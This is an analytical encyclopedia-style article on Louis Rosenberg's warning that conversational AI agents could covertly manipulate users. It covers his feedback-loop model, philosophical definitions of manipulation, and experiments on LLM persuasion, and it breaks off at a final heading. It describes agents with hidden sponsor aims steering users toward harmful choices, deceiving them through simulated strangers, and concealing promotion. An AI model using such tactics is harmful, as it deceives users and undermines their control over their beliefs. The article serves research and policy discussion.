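# Louis Rosenberg's "The Manipulation Problem": conversational AI agents and targeted persuasion

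## Rosenberg's 2023 paper and where its argument came from

The American engineer Louis Rosenberg uses the term "AI Manipulation Problem" for a risk of conversational AI. The risk is that a company or state gives an AI system a goal, such as getting a person to buy or believe something, and the system talks to that person, observes the reaction and adjusts its approach until it succeeds. Rosenberg presented the idea to an academic audience in *The Manipulation Problem* (2023), a five-page paper for a workshop on generative AI at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. The workshop took place on 28 April 2023, and he posted the text to the preprint server arXiv on 19 June. Rosenberg ran no experiment for the paper, which is a position paper based on his reasoning about what the technology would soon allow.

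Rosenberg argues that people will unknowingly find themselves in live dialogue with AI agents that pursue somebody else's aim, and that these agents will be skilful enough to sell them particular products, convince them of particular falsehoods or get sensitive personal data out of them. He uses "conversational agent" to mean an AI system that engages a person in dialogue by text, voice or a simulated face. A virtual spokesperson is a conversational agent that has a human appearance and speaks for a third party, and Rosenberg expected this kind to be more persuasive. Many users felt safe with ChatGPT and LaMDA, then Google's language model, because both worked mainly through text, but the industry was already moving towards real-time voice and photorealistic faces. He wrote for policymakers and has since asked them to ban manipulation by such agents outright.

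### Why control over belief matters

The paper's subtitle calls conversational AI "a Threat to Epistemic Agency". Epistemic agency is people's control over their own beliefs, and philosophers disagree about how much of it anyone has, since people do not seem able to believe things just by deciding to. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, leaves that dispute open. He thinks it is enough that people can step back from a belief to some extent and reflect on it, and that most of them want an active part in forming what they believe. Epistemic agency also matters for responsibility. It is doubtful whether we can hold someone responsible for a belief formed by influences beyond her control, and beliefs guide how people treat one another.

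Coeckelbergh illustrates this with a woman called Claire, an example he borrows from the philosopher Bondy. Claire grew up among racists and believes that white people are superior, but later learns that science doesn't support the belief. AI may make it harder for her to give the belief up. A political manipulator can use AI to profile her and send her racist propaganda. Social media algorithms can leave her in an "epistemic bubble", where she never hears other voices, even though nobody planned it. AI may also show her statistics, such as a correlation between skin colour and success in her society, that make her more inclined to keep the belief even though they don't establish a cause. She remains free to change her mind throughout, but doing so takes more effort, which makes it easier to keep the old belief.

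Rosenberg's scenario fits the manipulator case, but Coeckelbergh is writing mostly about social media, where Claire can read propaganda or scroll past it. A conversational agent could answer each of her doubts as she voiced it. That might make her belief much harder still to revise. It might also make revising it easier, because a patient agent with no sponsor could be exactly the help Claire needs. Loss of epistemic agency therefore doesn't follow from the conversation alone. Rosenberg's argument also needs the third party whose goal the agent is pursuing and whom the user may not know about.

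### From an advertising patent to a warning

Rosenberg came to the subject from augmented reality, the technology of placing computer-generated objects in a person's view of real surroundings. In the early 1990s he built an early interactive augmented reality system at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, and part of the research concerned what makes people accept a virtual object as really there. He explains the principle in *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) with the example of a hiker whose walking stick sinks into mud. The hiker feels this only in the hand, but the brain places the softness in the ground ahead. The brain can also place virtual objects in the surroundings if sight, sound and touch agree closely enough. In his experiments, a mismatch of as little as 70 milliseconds could spoil the effect, but the images did not have to be perfect.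 A simulated person might therefore seem present in the room without looking flawless.

Rosenberg founded the virtual reality company Immersion Corporation in 1993, then the augmented reality company Outland Research, and in 2014 Unanimous AI, which he still runs. Unanimous AI makes software for pooling the judgement of groups and sells products built on conversational agents. Rosenberg therefore has a commercial stake in conversational agents, and he objects to one use of them.

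Rosenberg once proposed that use himself in *Methods and Apparatus for Conversational Advertising* (2006), a US patent application that he cites in his chapter on augmented reality. He first filed it in provisional form in June 2005. The application begins with advertisers' complaint that viewers leave the room during commercials or fast-forward through them on a TiVo. Rosenberg proposed an automated agent that would talk with the viewer about a product, ask questions, measure how much the viewer took part and give rewards, such as free films or music, in proportion. To catch people who were responding without paying attention, the software would check that their answers made sense. For example, it would accept "green" but not "yes" as an answer to a question about the viewer's favourite car colour.

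This design already contains much of what he later warned about. The system keeps a profile of the user that may include income, political affiliation, medical conditions and temperament. It fits the agent to the profile, so that an elderly man from rural Texas hears a slow male voice with a Texas accent. If a user spends more time with an agent that has a certain look, tone or "conversing strategy", the system records this and uses the same approach more often.

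The 2005 system also differed in important ways from the agents Rosenberg warned about in 2023. It measured whether people were paying attention, not whether they were being persuaded. People earned rewards and could see them add up as they talked. The agent relied largely on scripted passages, with branches for expected answers, because no software of the time could improvise a sales pitch. By 2023 Rosenberg was writing that he had been tracking the danger for almost two decades. The dates are consistent with this, but the application presents conversational advertising as a solution to the sponsors' problem.

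Manipulation had become an explicit theme by 2016. Rosenberg's list of his *Writings* includes an April 2016 essay in the online magazine Futurism titled "AI isn't Just About Intelligence, but Manipulating Humanity". In July, four months after DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, he published *Are we destined to be out-played by A.I.?* (2016). In it, an alien lands in New York and challenges humanity to a game of Go. He has spent years studying replays of the top human players, and they have never seen him play. The same imbalance appears in Rosenberg's later work on persuasion, where the agent has a file on a user who knows nothing about it.

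Rosenberg turned next to the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds on which Facebook spent more than $10 billion in 2021. In *Regulation of the Metaverse* (2022), he argued that the danger came more from the business model than from the headsets, because companies funded by advertising would control everything a user saw and would track gaze, gait and facial expression. People can usually recognize an advertisement on a flat screen and discount it. In a virtual world, he argued, a stranger who strikes up a conversation might be one of an advertiser's "agenda-driven conversational agents", and the user might never find out. Algorithms would choose the stranger's hair, clothes and voice to suit the target, much as the patent application had matched accents to listeners. He later cites a second 2022 paper, on marketing in the metaverse, among his sources for the virtual spokesperson.

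After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the headset was no longer essential. A large language model could hold an unscripted conversation and keep track of what had been said, and an ordinary webcam could capture the user's facial expressions.

### The contrast with the control problem

Rosenberg made that case in *The profound danger of conversational AI*, published on the technology site VentureBeat on 4 February 2023, nearly three months before the workshop. He compared his "manipulation problem" with what AI researchers call the control problem, the possibility that an artificial superintelligence pursues goals that conflict with people's and cannot be stopped. He thought the control problem was a valid concern but probably not the greatest one.

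One of his reasons was that the means of manipulation already existed, while most of the more than 700 AI experts in a survey he cited put human-level machine intelligence at least 30 years away. This reason has weakened since, and Rosenberg no longer relies on it. By January 2026 he expected AI to reshape society within four to seven years, and in the augmented reality chapter he says an agent's superior intelligence would help make it harder to resist.

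His other reason does not depend on any forecast. The control problem requires an AI with its own goals, whereas the manipulation problem requires only a competent system and someone to give it an objective, whether a corporation, a government or what he calls a rogue despot. Such a system can manipulate users while following its operator's instructions exactly, so research into keeping AI under its operator's control would not protect them. This partly explains why Rosenberg takes his case to regulators, since in his view the people who set the objective are the ones to restrain.

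Rosenberg is less careful about how well such agents would work. He writes that older influence campaigns are like buckshot fired at a flock of birds, and that conversational agents will be more like heat-seeking missiles. He ends by observing that AI already beats the best chess and poker players, and concludes that an average person would have "no chance at all" against a conversational campaign. That is a big step, because chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, while a person can defeat a conversational campaign by losing interest and leaving the conversation. Experiments are needed to establish whether AI persuades people that effectively, and the essay presents none.

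### From chatbots to AI worn on the body

For the rest of 2023, Rosenberg wrote mainly about chatbots and simulated faces. *Worried About AI?*, which he wrote for the think tank CEPA that July, still describes the agent as something a user comes across. The agent draws on a stored profile and probes for more information as it talks.

By May 2024, Rosenberg's subject was the personal assistant. He wrote *Agents of manipulation* for VentureBeat in the week that OpenAI released GPT-4o, which could detect emotion from a voice or a face, and Google announced Project Astra, an assistant that would see and hear its user's surroundings. A virtual spokesperson has data about you but is unfamiliar, whereas you choose to have an assistant, and it may read your email, filter your news and remind you about the laundry. It could know more about you than any human ever has. Rosenberg also expected people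 without an assistant to feel at a disadvantage, until using one hardly seemed a choice. All this makes it harder to notice when an assistant is speaking for a third party. Most people are wary of a salesman, but an assistant that gives good advice all day has already earned some trust when a sponsor pays to influence what it says.

He went on to write about assistants worn on the body, in earbuds, pendants and smart glasses. The mood of these pieces varies. VentureBeat's page of his essays lists one about the "Whisperverse", in which AI-powered influence reaches people through their ears, and a cheerful one about how AI agents would "give us superpowers in 2025". In the cheerful one, he describes a tool as an external thing we pick up to overcome our limits, and says technology companies were about to start selling abilities instead. In the augmented reality chapter, which first appeared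 in a 2025 book, he imagines the assistants as "Electronic Life Facilitators", or ELFs, cute creatures that hover at the wearer's shoulder and point things out. They would see and hear whatever the wearer did, and could speak up without being asked.

Around the end of 2025 Rosenberg turned the contrast into a warning. In a VentureBeat essay on "daily whispers" he argued that AI was changing from a tool people use into a prosthetic they wear, and he repeated the argument in *AIs are not Jobs-ian 'bicycles of the mind'* (2026). Steve Jobs had called the personal computer a bicycle for the mind, and a bicycle leaves its rider in charge. Rosenberg distinguishes tools from prosthetics by their inputs and outputs. A tool takes in human effort and amplifies it, as a bicycle does when it lets a rider go faster than anyone can run. A mental prosthetic takes in the wearer's words and behaviour, and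 its output feeds back into the wearer's thinking, forming a loop around the person. With such a device, he writes, we no longer know whether the user, the agent or the company behind it is steering.

This definition is shaky because plenty of tools also send something back to the people who use them. The walking stick in Rosenberg's own chapter lets the hiker feel the mud and change his step. A social media feed takes in behaviour and returns material that shapes opinion, though nobody has to wear it. Prosthetics aren't sinister in themselves either. A good artificial leg responds to its wearer all day, but, like the stick, it has no sponsor. Wearing the device matters in practice because it gives the agent more to observe and more chances to speak, but the threat still comes from whoever sets the objective, as it did in February 2023. In May 2024 Rosenberg had himself warned that assistants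 could become "the ultimate tool of persuasion", and the device is still a tool for the advertiser who pays for what it says.

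## How the feedback loop around a user works

Rosenberg uses the same model for chatbots and for AI worn on the body. He takes it from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering a system towards a goal. His standard example is a thermostat. The owner of a house sets a temperature, a thermometer measures the actual temperature, and the thermostat switches the heating on when the house is too cold and off when it is too warm. This is a closed loop, because each measurement determines what the heating does next. A heater on a timer runs in an open loop, because it comes on at six every morning whatever the temperature.

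### From a house to a conversation

In *The Manipulation Problem*, Rosenberg puts a person where the house was. The other parts have counterparts too.

| Part of the loop | Heating a house | Persuading a user |
|---|---|---|
| Reference (the goal) | Chosen temperature | Influence objective of a company or state |
| System | House | User |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Chat window, microphone or camera |
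| Measured behaviour | Indoor temperature | Words, tone of voice, facial expression, eye movement |
| Controller | Thermostat | AI agent |
| Controller's output | Heat | What the agent says and how it says it |

The controller acts on the gap between the goal and the measurement. When a house is two degrees too cold, it turns on the heat. Similarly, when a customer says the car costs too much, the agent has to find a remark that will bring him closer to the goal. The loop can run in a text chat because the customer's words provide enough feedback. Voice and video give the agent more information, and Rosenberg expects cameras to detect things that people miss, such as very brief facial expressions and faint changes in complexion as blood flow shifts.

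The process has four steps: influence the user, sense the reaction, adjust the tactics and repeat. In *Conversational Agents*, Rosenberg illustrates them with an agent whose task is to spread misinformation about a political candidate. The agent uses stored data to choose its style, perhaps casual and emotional for one user and formal and logical for another. It also mentions the user's profession or interests. When the user answers, the agent works out whether their resistance is factual or emotional and picks a counter-argument to match. The cycle repeats until the user accepts the claim, though the user could also lose interest first, which Rosenberg doesn't mention.

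Loops of this kind are older than chatbots. A social media feed uses past clicks to choose the next post, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that such a system may gain from making its users more predictable. But a feed records only that someone scrolled past a post, not their reason for doing so.

### A fast loop and a slow one

The misinformation agent had information about the user before the conversation began. Besides the feedback loop within a conversation, which takes seconds, a slower loop runs from one conversation to the next. The platform records how each person reacts and uses this to determine whether facts, emotional appeals or playing on insecurities works best on them. Rosenberg writes that these systems would keep getting better at "playing you".

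Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, make a similar distinction for robots. A robot that turns to face whoever is speaking adapts to the moment and needs no memory of anyone. If it also keeps and updates a lasting model of one person, it can fit its behaviour to that person. The loops can run separately. An agent that forgets everyone at the end of a chat can still answer objections during the chat, and a charity that sends each donor the kind of letter they last responded to has a slow loop with no conversation.

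The slow loop accumulates mistakes as well as records, so it is not necessarily the more powerful one. Andriella and colleagues warn that sparse data lead to unreliable inferences, and that a system with little history on a user may fall back on stereotypes. A stored model can also become outdated as the user changes. If an agent concluded in March that a user is easily swayed by emotional appeals, that may no longer be true by June.

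### The couple in the coffeehouse

In Rosenberg's fullest example, from his chapter on augmented reality, the loop runs without the user speaking. A man who is thinking of buying a car sits in a coffeehouse wearing AI-powered glasses. A sponsor has paid the platform for the right to target him.

The glasses track his gaze, so the controller can wait until he looks away and then place a simulated couple at a nearby table. When he looks back, they seem to be ordinary customers. They start with small talk, just loud enough for him to overhear. He smiles slightly when one of them says something funny, and his pupils contract at a provocative remark. His reactions follow the remarks so closely that the controller can tell he is listening.

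The couple now mention how happy they are with the car they have just bought. His attention sharpens when they get to the engine, so they keep talking about performance, but it fades when they try the sound system, so they drop that subject. Each change of subject is an adjustment, and his reaction to it starts the next round of the loop. The controller may also use his posture, breathing and blood pressure. He thinks he is overhearing strangers and doesn't know that their conversation is based on his reactions.

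Part of what makes this disturbing is the deception, which would remain without feedback, because a couple reciting a fixed script would still be fake and the man would still be fooled. If they wore the sponsor's logo, he would know what he was listening to, but the feedback loop would still run. The sensor data is also a poor guide to whether he is persuaded. The sponsor wants a sale, but the controller measures attention, and a man may listen closely to talk about an engine because his brother's broke down. Rosenberg's 2005 conversational advertising system had the same problem, since people could take part without being persuaded.

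### How much an agent could gain by adjusting

A small calculation gives an idea of what the adjusting is worth. The numbers are an illustration and come from no experiment. Suppose half of all users are type A and half are type B. A factual pitch persuades 30% of type A and 10% of type B, and an emotional pitch does the reverse. An agent that gives everyone the same pitch persuades 20%, whichever it picks. An agent that reads the type correctly 80% of the time persuades more:

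0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%

Now suppose people differ less, so that the better pitch works on 22% and the worse one on 18%. The fixed pitch still persuades 20%, but an agent that never misreads anybody persuades only 22%.

More generally, let *q* be the chance of reading a user correctly, *h* the success rate of the better pitch and *l* that of the worse. The gain over a fixed pitch is then (*q* − ½)(*h* − *l*). An agent that guesses gains nothing, and one that is right less than half the time does worse than a fixed pitch. The sensors Rosenberg lists affect only *q*, not the difference between *h* and *l*, which depends on how much people vary in what persuades them.

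The agent also learns little about a user from one refusal. In the first case, with rates of 30% and 10%, it starts with a 50% chance that a user is type A. If the factual pitch fails, that chance falls only to about 44%, because most type A users refuse the factual pitch too. The agent therefore needs finer cues or a long record, and Rosenberg expects it to have both. It could also just try the other pitch. If the first attempt does no harm to the second, the two together persuade 37% of users. A leaflet with both arguments would persuade the same share, so some of what looks like skilful adjustment may be persistence.

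### What separates manipulation from persuasion

The loop alone doesn't distinguish manipulation from persuasion, because a good tutor follows the same four steps. She explains fractions, sees the child frown, draws a cake and watches again. A doctor urging treatment on a frightened patient also follows them, as does an honest salesperson who hears that a customer has three children and stops talking about the two-seater. Rosenberg partly concedes the overlap in the 2023 paper, where he says that people usually call these steps a conversation. His definition there excludes the honest cases only because it contains the word "manipulates", which he leaves unexplained.

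Plenty of manipulation happens in full view, so a hidden purpose may not be the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as examples. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds the estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies before a viewing. Buyers may know what the smell is for and still find the place homely. Similarly, an AI agent could announce its sponsor and then exploit the user's guilt. Carroll and colleagues do note that people cannot consent to an influence they are unaware of and may fail to resist it, which fits the coffeehouse well. But Klenk also objects that defining manipulation by its hidden purpose shifts the burden onto victims, since the obvious remedy is to tell people to be more alert.

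Other philosophers look at how the influence affects a person's reasoning. If manipulation must bypass reasoning altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, Rosenberg's agent would seldom manipulate anyone, because it argues and answers objections. If every appeal to feeling counts as manipulation, a graphic picture of what smoking does to the body manipulates smokers, which is far from obvious.

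A more promising view is that manipulators exploit reasoning. The philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it works. Klenk similarly counts influence as manipulative when it is meant to be effective and its method was not chosen in order to show the person good reasons.

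Klenk's criterion comes closest to describing what is wrong with Rosenberg's loop. A controller that optimizes only for sales will keep whatever raises them, and nothing in the loop measures whether the argument was true. The tutor is different because she would stop using the cake if it produced right answers through a misunderstanding. The criterion also applies when nobody intends to manipulate. Klenk describes software that tests versions of a web page and automatically keeps the most effective one. That version may be manipulative even though nobody chose it for that reason. Similarly, a sponsor could instruct an agent to make sales and never learn what it said to make them.

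It might also matter whose interest the influence serves. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) call an AI system's communication manipulative if the person's response benefits the system and results from bypassed deliberation, a faulty state of mind or pressure. They judge benefit by the objective the system pursues, and acknowledge that their definition may be too broad, since it could include a joke that briefly misleads before the punchline. A virtual spokesperson's influence benefits its sponsor. But an honest car salesperson also works for someone else, and may still help the customer choose the right car.

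People can also manipulate someone for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a hypothetical example in which a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. He is helping her keep to her own decision, though it would have been better to find another way.

In the coffeehouse example, the man doesn't know the couple's purpose, they say whatever holds his attention, and the sponsor benefits. The combination makes the example convincing but leaves open how to judge cases with only some of these features.

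### Whether the user asked for it

In the essay where he calls AI a prosthetic, Rosenberg (2026) proposes that an agent should not form a closed loop to talk users into any action, belief or decision that they "did not explicitly request" its help with. Even when users do request help, he would allow such loops only in medicine, health and education, and only for people who opt in.

A smoker who wants to quit seems an easy case. *A Hybrid Model Predictive Control Strategy for Optimizing a Smoking Cessation Intervention* (Timms, Rivera and colleagues, 2014) describes a feedback loop that aims for zero cigarettes a day and as little craving as possible. A controller uses daily measurements of the patient's smoking and craving to adjust telephone counselling, nicotine lozenges and the drug bupropion. In a simulation, a patient who smoked about nine cigarettes a day quit when the controller chose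 the doses, but went back to smoking if left untreated. No real smokers took part, but a real smoker could ask for this treatment, and Rosenberg's test would allow it.

The test is harder to apply when the treatment is conversation. Klenk imagines a health assistant that looks at a user's purchases and tells him he should be ashamed of the meal he ordered. A quit-smoking agent might similarly find that shame works, or that invented stories about dying smokers work even better. The user asked for help quitting but may never have agreed to these methods. He may also ask for help in the morning and tell the agent to leave him alone that night. Rosenberg's rule doesn't settle whether the earlier request still counts, and a person who asks for help against temptation may want it to.

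Testing whether the user explicitly requested help has another weakness. Suppose she asks a sponsored agent for neutral advice on which car would suit a family of four, and it steers her towards its sponsor's model. She explicitly requested help with the decision, so the agent passes a literal reading of the test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, exaggerating one option's advantages probably works best on someone who believes the advice is objective, as her request shows she does. To catch this case, the test would have to require that she asked for the outcome the agent is pursuing, not just for help with the subject. Rosenberg's other conditions would catch it anyway, because buying a car is not a matter of health or education and he wants agents to disclose their sponsors.

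Read strictly, however, his test also rules out some honest persuasion. A medical agent that openly gives a reluctant patient sound reasons for a treatment would fail the test because the patient never asked to be persuaded, even though a human doctor who did the same would be doing the job properly.

### Where the thermostat comparison fails

In the quit-smoking loop, the smoker can count cigarettes, but Rosenberg's agent has no direct measure of belief. It has to infer belief from attention, tone and what people say, and people often agree just to be polite. Carroll and colleagues mention this tendency as a problem for researchers who ask users whether an AI has influenced them. An agent that asks "Does that make sense?" has the same problem.

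An agent that pursues a stand-in for belief, such as attention, may achieve it without changing what the user believes. Kenton and colleagues describe a system that learned to summarize text by maximizing its score from a model that predicted human ratings. Eventually its summaries scored highly on the model, but people rated them poorly. Similarly, the couple in the coffeehouse could hold the man's attention by arguing with each other, without persuading him to buy a car.

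Delays also make the loop harder to control. Timms and colleagues, who had data from a clinical trial with 400 participants to model how smokers respond, allow for a three-day delay before a change in bupropion takes effect and for stress from outside the treatment. A controller that ignores such a delay will keep raising the dose before the first one has had time to work. People can also take days to change their minds, perhaps after talking to a friend, and an agent that mistakes the delay for failure may push harder and become less persuasive.

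The most important difference between a user and a house with a thermostat is that people can notice when someone is trying to influence them, and they can argue back, lie, keep a straight face or leave. In the illustration above, an agent that read users correctly 80% of the time persuaded 26% of them. If its adjustments made a quarter of users so suspicious that they refused everything, it would persuade 19.5%, slightly fewer than an agent that gave everyone the same pitch. The sponsor therefore has a practical reason to hide the persuasion from the man in the coffeehouse, because he cannot resist a sales pitch that he thinks is two strangers chatting about their car.

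## Do AI agents persuade better than people, and does adapting help?

Rosenberg compares AI agents to a good car salesman, who watches the customer and changes his pitch. His May 2024 VentureBeat essay describes a salesperson who starts with friendly banter, asks questions to bring out the customer's reservations and then tailors the arguments to them. Since people already do this, it isn't obvious what AI adds. Rosenberg addresses this objection in an early 2025 VentureBeat essay, where he says AI agents will make human salespeople "look like amateurs". His chapter on augmented reality gives the reasons, as seven asymmetries between agent and user.

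| Asymmetry | The agent's advantage |
|---|---|
| Familiarity | It has personal data about the user, who knows nothing about it |
| Emotion | It can read the user's feelings, while its own face and voice are fabricated |
| Continuity | The platform learns what works on the user, who may think each agent is a stranger |
| Information | It can produce more facts than the user can check during the conversation |
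| Strategy | Its training can cover sales, negotiation and cognitive biases |
| Intelligence | It may soon reason and plan better than the user |
| Authority | The user may defer to it as the smarter of the two |

These points compare the agent with the user, but the objection compares it with a human salesman. He also knows more about cars than his customer, has training in sales tactics and can fake a smile, and his dealership may keep records on its customers. The agent's advantage over him is largely a matter of degree, and measuring it requires testing the two against each other.

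Rosenberg doesn't offer a test that compares AI agents with people at persuasion. His example of AI's skill at strategy is DeepNash, a DeepMind system that learned in 2022 to bluff human players at Stratego, a board game in which players hide the ranks of their pieces. DeepNash didn't have to persuade its opponents to do anything, and they had agreed to play. As evidence of AI's intelligence, he cites its scores on tasks such as image recognition, coding and medical diagnosis, which don't involve persuasion either.

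### AI against human persuaders

Rosenberg cites one early trial comparing AI with human persuaders. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes how 820 people debated online for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, GPT-4 received its opponent's age, gender, education, politics and similar details. People who faced this version had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human. When GPT-4 didn't have the details, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. With at most 150 debates in each condition, the trial was too small to show how much the details had added.

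Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran a far bigger study, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to an AI or a human. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

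The AI was more persuasive than every group. It moved people 8.2 points further than the ordinary persuaders did, 5.9 further than the canvassers, 5.6 further than the tournament's best and 4.6 further than the debaters. The debaters themselves moved people 8.3 points, so the AI's lead over them was substantial. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters chat with the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, these debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation but were not significantly more persuasive.

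The AI's lead vanished when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It had been writing 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. With these limits, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. It could still read every reply and answer every objection, but adapting helped it no more than it helped a skilled human, so the salesperson objection holds up well on this point.

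This complicates Rosenberg's expectation that a virtual spokesperson will be more persuasive than text. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply takes two minutes to say. An agent with a voice and face might therefore lose much of the text agent's advantage, especially since human persuaders speak faster than they type. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test speech, however.

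Their fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or a canvasser. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more. The canvassers had to persuade strangers by typing, and the donors were giving away money they had only just received. Hackenburg and colleagues also acknowledge that experienced salespeople, whom Rosenberg says AI will beat, might do better than anyone they tested.

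### What makes the AI persuasive

The number of claims the AI made explains much of its lead. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted how much people changed their views better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as whether they felt lied to had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were wrong. Of Rosenberg's seven asymmetries, the one in information has the best support.

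The questions and banter of Rosenberg's skilled salesperson did less well. Human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts.

Personal data made little difference in the largest study of AI persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Some models received a person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and others were trained on such data along with people's age, gender and politics. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to the effect of a conversation, and no method added more than one point. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised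 the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

With that instruction, 62% of the claims made by the most persuasive version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But when the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, so the errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims than the reason people changed their minds.

The personalization result counts against the familiarity asymmetry, though the models had only a few facts about each person, far less than a year of their email would provide. It is much weaker evidence about the feedback loop, because the models adapted in real time with or without personal data, reading each reply before writing their next message.

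Comparing a conversation with a fixed message is a closer test of whether adapting helps. In the 2025 study, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and contained more material, so adaptation may not explain their advantage. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI's persuasiveness relative to humans did not differ significantly between interactive and one-off formats, although only four of the twelve cases it covered were interactive.

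A clean test of whether adapting helps would give two groups conversations of the same length with the same number of claims. One group would get replies to what they had written, and the other would get replies meant for someone else. Nobody seems to have run this test on people. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that learns to choose a psychological strategy for each situation. This raised its success rate, but the system was persuading other language models.

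The 2025 study includes something close to Rosenberg's controller. At every turn, a model wrote at least a dozen possible replies. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, read the dialogue so far and picked the reply it predicted would change the person's mind most. This added 2.3 points for freely available models and about 0.6 for the leading commercial ones. With the freely available models, the chosen replies also contained about 1.15 more factual claims per conversation. At the study's average of 0.3 points per claim, these would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points. The rest could come from fitting the reply to the person, or from picking replies that would have worked better on anyone.

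### Reading the user's body

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, went further by giving a chatbot its users' heart rate and pupil size, measured by a virtual reality headset. Each of the 24 participants had four conversations in which the chatbot argued against an opinion they held, and it received the measurements in half of these. Participants learned about the sensing only after the second conversation. Before that, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the data and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, they moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without.

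This is the closest anyone has come to testing the coffeehouse scenario, but it doesn't isolate the effect of sensing. Wei and colleagues removed the data together with the chatbot's instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. The chatbot with the data also asked fewer questions, so it may just have sounded more confident. Giving it another person's heartbeat readings, with the same instructions, would show whether the person's own readings mattered.

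Tone of voice has been tested even less. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), 24 people spoke aloud with an AI and changed their views more than a control group did, but the software turned their speech into text before the AI responded.

Some of AI's persuasive power may come from how people treat it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which all participants argued with a language model about questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, but some believed it was a person. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, because they saw little point in arguing with something that couldn't change its mind. If that is right, an AI spokesperson that passes for human might meet more resistance than an obvious machine, which is the opposite of what Rosenberg expects.

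### When the agent has a hidden aim

In most of these experiments the AI argued openly for a position. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied agents that posed as helpers. The 233 participants faced hypothetical decisions about money or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. One group had a neutral agent, a second had an agent with a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, and a third had an agent with the same aim and a set of established psychological tactics.

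In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the hidden-aim agent, 41.5% with the agent that also had tactics and 12.8% with the neutral agent. In the financial scenarios, the rate with tactics was 59.6%. The paper's results section gives 61.4% for the hidden aim alone and 28.3% for the neutral agent, while its abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%. The gap between the hidden-aim and neutral agents is large on either set of figures. But no group made the decisions without an agent, so part of the gap reflects the neutral agent's good advice.

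Giving an agent the list of tactics hardly changed people's decisions, which is some evidence against the strategy asymmetry. But the language model was presumably trained on plenty of sales advice, so the agent without the list may have learned the tactics anyway. Most people found the manipulative agents helpful.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book they would actually receive, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Among people using an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one. The share was only slightly higher, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. When the researchers gave the chatbot an influence objective by telling it to promote those books, 61.2% chose one.

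A clear "Sponsored" label and a warning lowered the figure only to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant drop. Telling the chatbot to hide its persuasion lowered it to 40.7% and made people worse at spotting which books it was promoting. Concealment reduced selections of sponsored books by about a third, whereas Rosenberg assumes in the coffeehouse example that the agent can stay hidden without becoming less persuasive.

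The stakes were low, since most people in every group took a dollar when offered it in place of the book. It is easier to steer people between books they hardly want than to sell them a car.

### From paid participants to everyone else

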